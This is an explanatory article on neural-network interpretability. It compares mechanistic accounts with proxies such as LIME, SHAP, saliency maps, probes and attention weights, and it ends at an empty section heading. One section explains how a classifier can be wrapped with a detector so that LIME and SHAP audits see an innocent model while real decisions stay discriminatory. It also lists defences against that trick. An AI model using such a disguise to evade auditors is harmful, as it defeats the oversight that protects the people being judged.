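# Mechanistic and Proxy Explanations of Neural Networks: What Makes an Internal Account Faithful

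## What explanations of a network are built from, and two senses of "faithful"

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's outputs fit the training data. Engineers choose the architecture and the data, but nobody specifies how the trained network does its task. Interpretability research tries to find this out, or at least to give people a usable account of why a network produced a given output. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this research, looks for the explanation in the network's internal values and the steps that lead from one to the next.

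Researchers have better access to a network than a biologist has to a cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can read every weight, repeat every run exactly and change any internal value at any moment. This access is not enough to understand the network, because a list of several million multiplications does not show how it distinguishes a question from a command. Researchers therefore simplify, but a simplified account may predict the outputs correctly while describing a process that never took place inside the network, and this error is hard to notice. Researchers use the word "faithful" both for accounts that get the outputs right and for accounts that get the process right.

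### From input text to output scores

Most current work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, including every intermediate value, or activation, that it computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arithmetic, and a two-layer transformer is enough to follow it.

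The input text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a vector of (typically) several hundred numbers or more. The embeddings are the initial content of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every later component adds its result. Write h₀ for the embeddings. Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and the first layer computes

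h₁′ = h₀ + Attn₁(h₀)

h₁ = h₁′ + MLP₁(h₁′)

The second layer repeats this from h₁, so the stream ends up as

h₂ = h₀ + Attn₁(h₀) + MLP₁(h₁′) + Attn₂(h₁) + MLP₂(h₂′)

Attention moves information between positions. An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual vector at every position by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position it can draw on (in a language model, the position itself and the earlier ones). It divides these scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key, then applies the softmax function to turn them into positive attention weights that sum to 1. If only two positions are available and their scaled scores are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then takes the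 weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by a fourth matrix and adds the product to the residual stream.

The MLP works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ expands the residual vector into a longer one, σ is a nonlinear function and W₂ brings the result back to the original length. In the original transformer, σ was ReLU, which replaces every negative number with 0. The entries of the longer vector that σ produces are the MLP's activations, and researchers call each of them a neuron. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

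These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. For a fixed input, Barez and colleagues approximate it by adjusting the neighbouring weights and reweighting each component's contribution. Every output score is then a sum of contributions from the embeddings and from individual components, so an investigator can read off how much each component added directly. However, the sum does not explain how the network arrived at its answer, because MLP₂(h₂′) depends on everything the earlier components put into the stream.

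### Four kinds of material

An explanation can be built most directly from what the forward pass itself uses, namely weights, attention weights, neurons, and the outputs of heads or layers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these native parts of the network from units that have to be learned on top of it. For example, an investigator might explain an output by saying that a certain head gave most of its attention weight to an earlier name, copied information about that name to the last position, and so raised the name's output score. Every item in this explanation refers to a number that the investigator can look up and change.

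Other explanations use a surrogate, a simpler model that an investigator fits to the network's inputs and outputs. LIME (2016) is a well-known example. A surrogate may be easy to read, but its coefficients describe the surrogate itself, and the network never used them to compute its outputs.

Tools trained to read activations fall between these. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the activations at one layer. The probe reads the network's own activations but is not part of the network. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with a direction in activation space, d = αa₁ + βa₂ + b, where a₁ and a₂ are neurons. The investigator has to learn the coefficients α and β, which are not part of the network's computation. A successful probe therefore shows that information is available at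 a layer, but showing that the network uses it takes a further experiment. Some researchers go further and replace the original layers in a copy of the network with trained, more readable parts.

Finally, a language model can describe its own reasoning in words. This description is another output of the network, and training does not guarantee that it reports the process behind the output it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class self-explanation with post-hoc interpretability, i.e. accounts that correlate with behaviour, and they cite several experiments in which models did not reliably describe what had produced their answers. Surrogates and verbal reports are both proxy explanations, in that each stands in for the network's computation.

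Gradients are hard to classify here. The gradient of an output score with respect to a value is the rate at which the score would change if that value changed by a tiny amount. Investigators compute it exactly from the network's own weights and activations, without a fitted model. The forward pass does not use the gradient, though, and the gradient describes only very small changes. For example, the gradient of max(a, b) with respect to a is 0 at the point (3, 7), which suggests that a has no influence, but raising a to 10 changes the output from 7 to 10. Mueller and colleagues therefore hold that gradient methods are not causal, because they do not directly establish what would happen under a different value, and treat the gradient as a local approximation of a component's effect.

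It also matters what the gradient is taken with respect to. A saliency map uses the gradient of an image classifier's output with respect to each pixel. Barez and colleagues note that such a map can mark influential regions of the picture but does not show how the network represents them. Taking the gradient with respect to internal activations instead comes close to mechanistic work. Testing N components one at a time takes a number of forward passes proportional to N, while a gradient approximation called attribution patching covers all of them with a small, fixed number of forward and backward passes. The approximation is sometimes wrong, so it is safer to use it to choose which components to test than to replace the test.

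### Same outputs or same steps

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network on the inputs under consideration, and mechanistically faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the second property "explanatory faithfulness" and define it in terms of activations. Their definition applies to an explanation E that is explicit enough to run as an algorithm. For each input from a distribution D, E gives predicted activations sᵢ at each layer i, and the network gives actual activations xᵢ. E is faithful to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at each layer over these inputs.

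Under this definition, faithfulness comes in degrees and applies to a particular range of inputs. An account that is faithful on English prose may not be faithful on computer code. The definition also excludes many ordinary explanations, such as "the model picked this word because of the context", because they don't predict any activations that could be compared with the network's.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, adopt the definition in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) but doubt that the layer is the right unit to match. Designers can often spread one computation over several layers or fit several computations into one layer, and researchers have found mechanisms that cross layer boundaries, so the number of layers is partly an arbitrary implementation choice. The paper's version of the definition requires an explanation to be detailed enough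 to reconstruct, within a stated tolerance, what each component it covers does, whether or not that component is a layer.

An explanation can also match a network's values without matching its causal structure. Suppose one formula accurately predicts the activations of layer 1 from the input, and a separate formula accurately predicts those of layer 2, also from the input. Together they would still not show how layer 2 gets its values from layer 1. When they restate their view, Ayonrinde and Jaburi do ask that the explanation's causal structure match the network's at each stage. Gauderis and colleagues suggest including this requirement by measuring the explanation's error on runs in which someone has altered internal values, as well as on ordinary runs.

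Researchers still cannot compare an explanation with the network's true algorithm, because that algorithm is what they are trying to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond with an argument from the philosophy of science that a theory which keeps making accurate new predictions is probably close to the truth, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. By the same reasoning, an explanation is probably close to what the network does if it predicts activations at every layer and interventions confirm that those activations represent something. The argument depends on the strength of these tests, and they concede that the significance levels researchers use in practice may be much too weak to support the conclusion.

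The same paper sets four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability. It must be model-level, which means it explains the neural network, not the larger software system that samples words from the network's probabilities, calls tools or combines several models. It must be ontic, meaning that the entities in it are real. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes but is not ontic, because there is no aether. It must be causal-mechanistic, which requires a chain from cause to effect without gaps. Saying that a cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms refers to real things but gives no such steps. A general law is not enough either. "All metals expand when heated" covers a hot metal rod, but the mechanism is that the rod's atoms vibrate more strongly and so move further apart on average.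 Lastly, the explanation must be falsifiable, so that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

The third condition is close to what philosophers of science mean by a mechanism, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. This condition is also the hardest to meet, because most studies cover one component or one behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), accommodates such partial work by grading methods on a scale. Methods that generate end-to-end causal explanations rank highest, followed by methods that explain a part that can later be used in such an explanation, and then by methods whose results do not contribute to one.

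### Why a complete trace explains so little

One fully accurate explanation of how a network f gets from input x to output y is the whole computation, with every product, sum and activation written down in order. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. Its predicted activations match the real ones perfectly because they are copied from the network's own computation.

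The trace is also close to useless. A network with 100 million weights performs roughly 100 million multiplications for each token, and the trace lists them all without showing which ones mattered or what they had in common with those on the next input. Each new input requires a new trace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that the length of an explanation people could understand should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of inputs, but a trace meets neither condition.

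An explanation must therefore compress. One can describe a pendulum's position over an hour with thousands of measurements, or with one equation and the starting conditions. The equation is shorter because it uses a regularity in the motion, which also lets a person predict the next swing. Shortness alone is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the document it encodes but no easier to understand.

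Gauderis and colleagues express the trade-off as the length of the explanation plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour from it, both in bits. A trace is enormous but needs no corrections, while an empty explanation leaves everything to the corrections. They propose setting a limit on the error beforehand and choosing the simplest explanation that stays within it, though they grant that simplicity depends on the reader's concepts and purposes.

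The limit is a choice that depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to steer a chatbot's tone can accept a rough account that would be worthless as a guarantee about a safety-critical system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they extend it to the metric that defines precision. A claim that an explanation is "faithful" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs, the measure and the tolerance.

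### Two programs for the larger of two numbers

A function small enough to check by hand shows how the two senses of "faithful" differ. Two programs each return the larger of two numbers, a and b. The flag program stores f, which is 1 if b exceeds a and 0 otherwise, and returns b if f is 1 and a if f is 0. The difference program stores d = |a − b| and returns (a + b + d)/2. On the input (3, 7), the flag program stores 1 and returns 7, while the difference program stores 4 and returns (3 + 7 + 4)/2, which is also 7.

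In exact arithmetic, the two programs give the same output for every pair of numbers, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. Gradients with respect to the inputs do not help either. At (3, 7), both programs have gradient 0 for a and 1 for b. Yet the difference program's d does not encode the flag, since d is 4 for both (3, 7) and (7, 3). If someone offered the flag program as an explanation of the difference program, it would have perfect behavioural faithfulness but describe the steps incorrectly.

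To tell the programs apart, an investigator has to change the stored value and observe the output. Ablation replaces a component's activation with a neutral value, such as zero, an average over many inputs, or a value drawn at random from other runs. Activation patching replaces it with the value the same component had on another specific input. In both cases, the rest of the computation then proceeds as usual.

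| Intervention during a run on (3, 7) | Flag program returns | Difference program returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| Set the stored value to 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Copy the stored value from a run on (10, 4) | 3 | 8 |
| Copy the stored value from a run on (1, 5) | 7 | 7 |

With f set to 0, the flag program returns 3 instead of 7. With d set to 0, the difference program returns (3 + 7 + 0)/2 = 5, which is neither of its inputs. Patching from (10, 4) sets f to 0 or d to 6, and the difference program then returns 8, which is in neither pair. Patching from (1, 5) changes nothing, because f and d have the same values there as on (3, 7). An investigator therefore has to choose an input to patch from for which the hypothesis under test predicts a change.

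Mueller and colleagues express the size of such a change as an indirect effect. If z is the internal value, z₁ its natural setting on input x, z₂ the replacement and m some measure of the output, then

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where "do" marks a value that the investigator has imposed. Setting the stored value to 0 on (3, 7) has an indirect effect of 7 − 3 = 4 in the flag program and 7 − 5 = 2 in the difference program.

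Ablation can mislead, depending on the replacement value. On the input (7, 3) the flag is already 0, so zero ablation has no effect and the flag seems unused, although the program depends on it. The flag program's last step can be written as a + f(b − a). If b is the larger number in half of all inputs, the average flag is ½, and mean ablation on (3, 7) gives 3 + ½ × 4 = 5. The difference program also returns 5 when d is set to 0, so a drop from 7 to 5 is compatible with both mechanisms. Patching from (10, 4) is more informative because it uses values that the programs actually produce and because the two hypotheses predict different results.

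The values stored in a real network are unlabelled. Researchers can test each head or neuron, but a concept may lie along a direction that combines many neurons. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers need a reader trained on the network's activations to propose one. They can then ablate the proposed direction to see whether the behaviour depends on it, or replace everything else to see whether that direction alone is enough to produce the behaviour. Each result rules out the explanations that predicted a different one, but researchers dispute whether exactly one true explanation would remain at the end.

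Outputs are still evidence about mechanism if the investigator chooses the inputs well. Williams and colleagues object to a sharp contrast between behavioural and mechanistic methods, and recommend looking for edge cases and failure patterns typical of a particular algorithm. The two programs differ in one such edge case, on a machine that stores whole numbers from 0 to 255 and starts again from 0 above that. For the input (200, 100), the flag program correctly returns 200. The difference program adds 200 and 100 and gets 44 instead of 300, then adds the difference between the inputs, 100, halves the total, and returns 72.

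## Fitted surrogates and heat maps: LIME, SHAP and saliency maps

LIME and SHAP are popular methods for explaining a single prediction of a trained model. Both run the model on altered copies of an input and fit a simple formula to the outputs. This requires no access to weights or activations, so it works on any kind of model, including one whose owner keeps its workings secret. For the same reason, neither method can distinguish two models with the same outputs, such as the flag program and the difference program. Saliency maps, the usual heat maps for image classifiers, do use the network's weights, but researchers found in 2018 that some of these maps hardly depend on the weights' values.

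### How LIME fits a formula to one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain the output of a model f on an input x, an investigator takes these steps:

1. Describe x as a list of ones and zeros that a person can read. For a text, each entry stands for the presence of a word. For a picture, each entry stands for a patch of similar pixels.
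2. Make several thousand altered copies by switching off random entries, i.e. deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run f on each copy z and record the output, such as the probability of one class.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to x, using πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
5. Select K entries with the Lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, and fit the coefficients of those K by least squares.

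The fitted formula g approximately minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies, and z′ is the copy z written as ones and zeros. The complexity penalty Ω(g) is infinite if g uses more than K entries and 0 otherwise. Ribeiro and colleagues call g "locally faithful" when it matches f near x. In the terms used here, that is behavioural faithfulness on a weighted sample around one input.

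The function max(a, b) on the input (3, 7) gives a small example. Suppose switching off a number means replacing it with 0. The four possible copies are (3, 7), (3, 0), (0, 7) and (0, 0), with outputs 7, 3, 7 and 0. If all four have equal weight, the best linear formula is 0.75 + 1.5a′ + 5.5b′, where a′ and b′ are 1 if the number is present and 0 if it is absent. The formula reasonably ranks b above a, but it gives 7.75 instead of 7 on the original input, because the effect of a depends on whether b is present and a linear formula cannot express that.

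Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest reporting how well g fits the samples. They also point out that the readable description may not include the property the model relies on. For example, a list of present and absent patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

### How SHAP divides the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which assigns credit to features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The investigator adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages the changes over all possible orders. In the example, if a comes first, it adds 3 and b then adds 4. If b comes first, it adds 7 and a adds nothing. The averages are 1.5 for a and 5.5 for b. Added to the starting value of 0, they sum to the output, 7.

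Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive formulas of this type, only the Shapley values meet three conditions. The starting value and the credits must sum to the model's output, a missing feature must get no credit, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's credit must not fall. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so the Kernel SHAP method estimates the credits by regression on a sample. It follows LIME's procedure but weights the copies differently. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three counts twice as much as a copy that keeps two.

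Because SHAP's attributions sum exactly to the model's output, inputs with the same explanation always have the same prediction. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) call this property consistency in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, and they proved that SHAP is perfectly consistent and LIME is not. But consistency relates explanations only to outputs, so a method can have it without describing any step between input and output.

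### Finding out which inputs matter

People who use surrogates often want to know which parts of the input a prediction depends on, not the internal steps, and altering the input is a direct way to find out. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on sparse regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any one input. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is one of the few tests in which the investigators knew the right answer, because the classifiers were simple enough to read, but the result may not extend to large networks.

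LIME can also expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it labelled animals by their background. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 people, first without explanations and then with the image patches LIME selected. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

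Another classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts it had not trained on. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. On religious and atheist web pages from other sources, its accuracy was only 57.3%. People could tell from the words LIME identified that the classifier was using the wrong inputs, without knowing how it combined them.

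### A classifier that hides its bias

Unlike these experiments, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers deliberate deception. An organisation wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier and expects a regulator to examine it with LIME or SHAP. The organisation can exploit the fact that altered copies of a record often look unlike real data. For instance, a random change to a personnel record may combine an age of 20 with 30 years of employment.

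The attack wraps the biased classifier f in a larger classifier e, which also contains an innocent classifier ψ and a detector:

e(x) = f(x) if the detector classifies x as real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

To build the detector, Slack and colleagues altered real records the way LIME or SHAP would, then trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to tell the altered records from the originals. Real applicants or defendants therefore mostly get f's decisions, while LIME and SHAP fit their formulas mostly to ψ's.

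The experiments used three public datasets. In each, f based its decisions entirely on a sensitive feature. ψ used a made-up feature unrelated to the sensitive one or, for the German data, the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table gives the results on records held out from training when ψ used a single innocent feature.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME explanations shifted to the innocent feature | SHAP explanations shifted away from the sensitive feature | Decisions on which e and f agree in the SHAP attack |
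|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime, 1,994 US communities | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit, 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterwards, while the made-up feature's coefficient rose from 0 to 0.42. In the LIME attack, e agreed with f on every held-out record, so the disguise did not reduce the discrimination. The SHAP attack was weaker. It changed up to a quarter of the real decisions, and when ψ used two innocent features, race stopped being the top-ranked feature in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases. A classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so it helps an auditor to run both.

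LIME's coefficients were a fair description of e on the altered copies, but it was a mistake to assume that they also described e on real records. Later defences therefore try to make the copies more realistic. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, lists several that use a data generator or synthetic replacement values. Carmichael and Scheirer's *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) instead uses anomaly detection, which gives the auditor a corrected explanation and a measure of adversarial behaviour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also recommends realistic sampling. Such sampling can restore agreement on real data if the investigator has a good model of what real data look like, but it adds no information about internal steps.

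### Heat maps and the randomisation tests

People usually view a saliency map as a heat map laid over the picture. Maps of the plain pixel gradient look grainy, so researchers developed variants:

- Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero whenever the backward calculation passes through a ReLU.
- GradCAM takes the activations of the last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters all over the picture) and weights them by their average gradients.
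- Guided GradCAM multiplies these two maps together.
- Gradient-times-input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value, and integrated gradients does something similar with gradients averaged along a path from a blank picture.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They took Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and replaced its trained weights with random ones, block by block, from the output end to the input end. They did the same with smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing, and also tried randomising one layer at a time.

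The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when no trained weights remained. With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had become random, so someone looking only at the pictures could have missed that the rank correlation between the signed values of the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

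In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8, and trained new networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled data. These networks had memorised the labels and did no better than chance on new pictures. The gradient and GradCAM maps again differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but they still marked most of the digit as relevant and would have looked plausible to an analyst.

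The tests work because training affects a network only through its weights. If a map stays the same when random weights replace the trained ones, it depends only on the picture and the architecture. Such a map would be the same for a network that recognises birds and one that guesses, so it cannot show what either has learned or help anyone find a fault. An untrained network can also serve as a control for methods that explain internal values.

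Adebayo and colleagues also explained why such maps look convincing. Edge detectors, standard image-processing tools with no trained parts, produce very similar pictures. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the surrounding ReLUs are active. That pattern is constant within a uniform area but changes at an edge, so even a random filter traces the outline of an object. Multiplying the gradient by the input has a similar effect. The background of a handwritten digit is all zeros, so the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, whatever the gradient is.

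*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the verdict on Guided Backpropagation by showing that the outcome of the weight randomisation test depends on the task and the data. If a picture contains one object, the map has little else to mark, whether or not the network is trained. The 2021 experiments therefore put two objects, such as a digit and a shape, in each picture and trained separate networks to classify one or the other. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both marked the object that determined the label and gave clearly different maps for a random network. Failing the test is a reason to suspect a map, but a map can pass and still be incorrect. The test remains in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps of a new image classifier.

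Smoothing makes a heat map easier to read, but the smoothed map may describe a function that the network does not compute. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the grain in a plain gradient map reflects how sharply ReLU networks respond to small changes in the input. Methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input, in effect explain a smoother surrogate of the network. The paper defines the "explanation gap" as the difference in fine detail between the original network's maps and the surrogate's.

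Even a correct heat map can fail to explain why a network would choose one class over another. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two almost identical heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

### Why agreement on outputs leaves the structure open

Rudin also describes how an accurate surrogate can identify the wrong cause. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data she studied, so a surrogate that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. But its explanation, that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black, would be a false account of the model's computation.

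Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. COMPAS's formula is secret, and Rudin claims only that it might not use race in this way. She recommends calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

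Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue more generally that when scientists use a network to study nature, a reliable network and a faithful explanation do not establish how the phenomenon works, even if both are perfect. A network is reliable if it predicts the phenomenon's outcomes accurately, and an explanation is faithful if it describes the network accurately. Testing for these properties uses no information about the phenomenon's structure, so it cannot confirm a claim about that structure. For example, a network might predict rain from the number of umbrellas in street photographs. A faithful explanation would correctly identify umbrellas as the basis for the prediction, even though umbrellas do not cause rain.

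Oh and Jin accept that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, which scientists must then support with independent theory or experiments. They apply the same limit to circuit-level accounts, because even a better account of a network describes only the network.

Their conclusion is about the world outside the network, but it rests on the premise that one system can track another's outputs without sharing its structure, and that premise also applies to surrogates. Raising a surrogate's agreement with a network from 90% to 100% would remove its wrong predictions, but would not settle whether the surrogate is mechanistically faithful.

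### Using an open language model to explain a closed one

Researchers outside the large AI companies often cannot inspect the models they most want to understand, so they study an open model and hope that the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such findings carry over. The surrogate here is a separate language model that was not fitted to the target.

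The Meta study compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, all released in 2024 or 2025. Its main dataset, BoolQ, consists of yes/no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts, the researchers recorded the log-odds of the two answers (the difference between their log-probabilities). They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. For every pair of models they computed r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that can be predicted by a linear function of the other's.

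The median r² was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. When the researchers removed single words instead, it was 0.719 for the log-odds but only 0.168 for the effects. Two models can therefore give similar answers while relying on different parts of the text. Attention weights were very similar across the open models (median r² of 0.904) but accounted for almost none of the variation in the effects of removing sentences.

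Part of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 comes from pooling questions whose true answer is yes with those whose true answer is no. Models that answer correctly have log-odds in two clusters, one for each answer, and this separation alone raises r². Within the yes questions, the medians were 0.498 for log-odds and 0.428 for removal effects. Within the no questions, they were 0.407 and 0.429. When both models answered correctly, removal effects had the higher median, at 0.559 compared with 0.214 for log-odds on yes questions. The data thus support the narrower conclusion that when models agree on answers, this is poor evidence that they agree on what the answers depend on.

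An open model can be quite informative about how a closed model responds to individual prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of the passage had the most influence on GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82% of the time, against 29% for chance and 63% for a simple word-overlap method. In the remaining prompts it was right 47% of the time. Results were similar for other closed models. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which its predictions were reliable.

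The method requires log-probabilities, which the Claude and GPT-5 families do not provide, so the researchers had to leave those models out. It also covers only tasks with a fixed set of answers. Removing a sentence tests its influence as an input, so even perfect agreement on these effects would not show that two models process the sentence in the same way.

### Models built to be interpretable

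Because of these problems, Rudin recommends against fitting explanations to opaque models in high-stakes decisions. She favors models simple enough for people to read, which need no separate explanation. She argues that if a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, people could use the surrogate instead. A surrogate that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a judge cannot tell whether a given case is one of them.

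Rudin's main example is a model with three if-then rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes. It predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. Rudin denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the data are tables of meaningful features. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, and interpreting the results helped the team correct the data. She acknowledges that readable models can be harder to compute, that few researchers have training in them, and that a company would struggle to charge for each prediction if customers could apply three rules by hand.

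A model made of three rules cannot produce fluent text, and Rudin herself grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) attempt a compromise between interpretability and capability for language. The team works at Guide Labs, the company that developed the model, and includes Adebayo, the first author of the saliency tests. The model, Steerling-8B, has an extra module between the transformer and the final matrix. The module expresses each output score as an exact sum of contributions from human-readable concepts and a remainder. To train it, the company built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and an automatic system that labelled over a trillion tokens with them.

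Madsen and colleagues report that the module makes up 4% of the model's parameters, and that training with it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow as they increased computing power a thousandfold. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the developer's own measurements, and the comparison with other models does not separate the effect of the module from the effect of training with less computing power. The sum is also exact only for the last step. The transformer still computes the concept values through many ordinary layers, and the list of concepts does not explain how.

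## Attention weights and probes: reading internal values without changing them

Explanations based on attention weights or probes, unlike those from LIME or SHAP, start from values inside the network. Experiments on text classifiers, and on a small transformer that predicts moves in a board game, show that such explanations may still not describe how the network reached its output.

### Heat maps made of attention weights

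Before transformers became standard, many language systems combined a recurrent network with a single attention layer. The recurrent network, often a BiLSTM, goes through the text in both directions and produces a vector hₜ, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention layer gives each hidden state an attention weight αₜ, and the last layer computes the prediction from the weighted sum:

ŷ = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ)

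Here θ is a vector of trained weights and σ turns the score into a probability. Researchers often displayed the attention weights αₜ as a heat map over the text and treated the words with the highest αₜ as the reason for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained such models to classify film reviews, tweets, news items and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about short texts, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

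For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they removed the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For the BiLSTM models, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Attention agreed about as weakly with word removal. Gradients and word removal generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

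The result was different for a simpler model in which each hidden state depends on only one word. Its average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect the recurrent network causes the problem. The hidden state at a word may contain information from the whole text, so a high weight on that position does not mean the word itself mattered.

### Different weights, same prediction

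For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

One of their examples is a negative film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The model put a high weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the probability stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the probability by a median of 0.006.

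Different attention weights can give the same score because the score θ · Σ αₜhₜ equals Σ αₜ(θ · hₜ), so each position contributes its weight αₜ times a fixed number θ · hₜ. Suppose a text has three words and these numbers are 2, 2 and −1. The weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 1.7, and so do the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, but a heat map would highlight the first word in one case and the second in the other. If the recurrent network has spread the sentiment of a review over most of its hidden states, many weightings will give nearly the same score.

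For many texts in every dataset, very different attention weights gave the same prediction. The clearest exception was the diabetes task, where the model had to determine from a discharge summary whether the patient had been diagnosed with diabetes. A few words are strong evidence for the diagnosis, and when the model attended to them, moving the weights to other words changed the prediction considerably.

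Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or word removal as the true measure of a word's importance, and they grant that many irrelevant words in a text could add noise to τ. They also acknowledge that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

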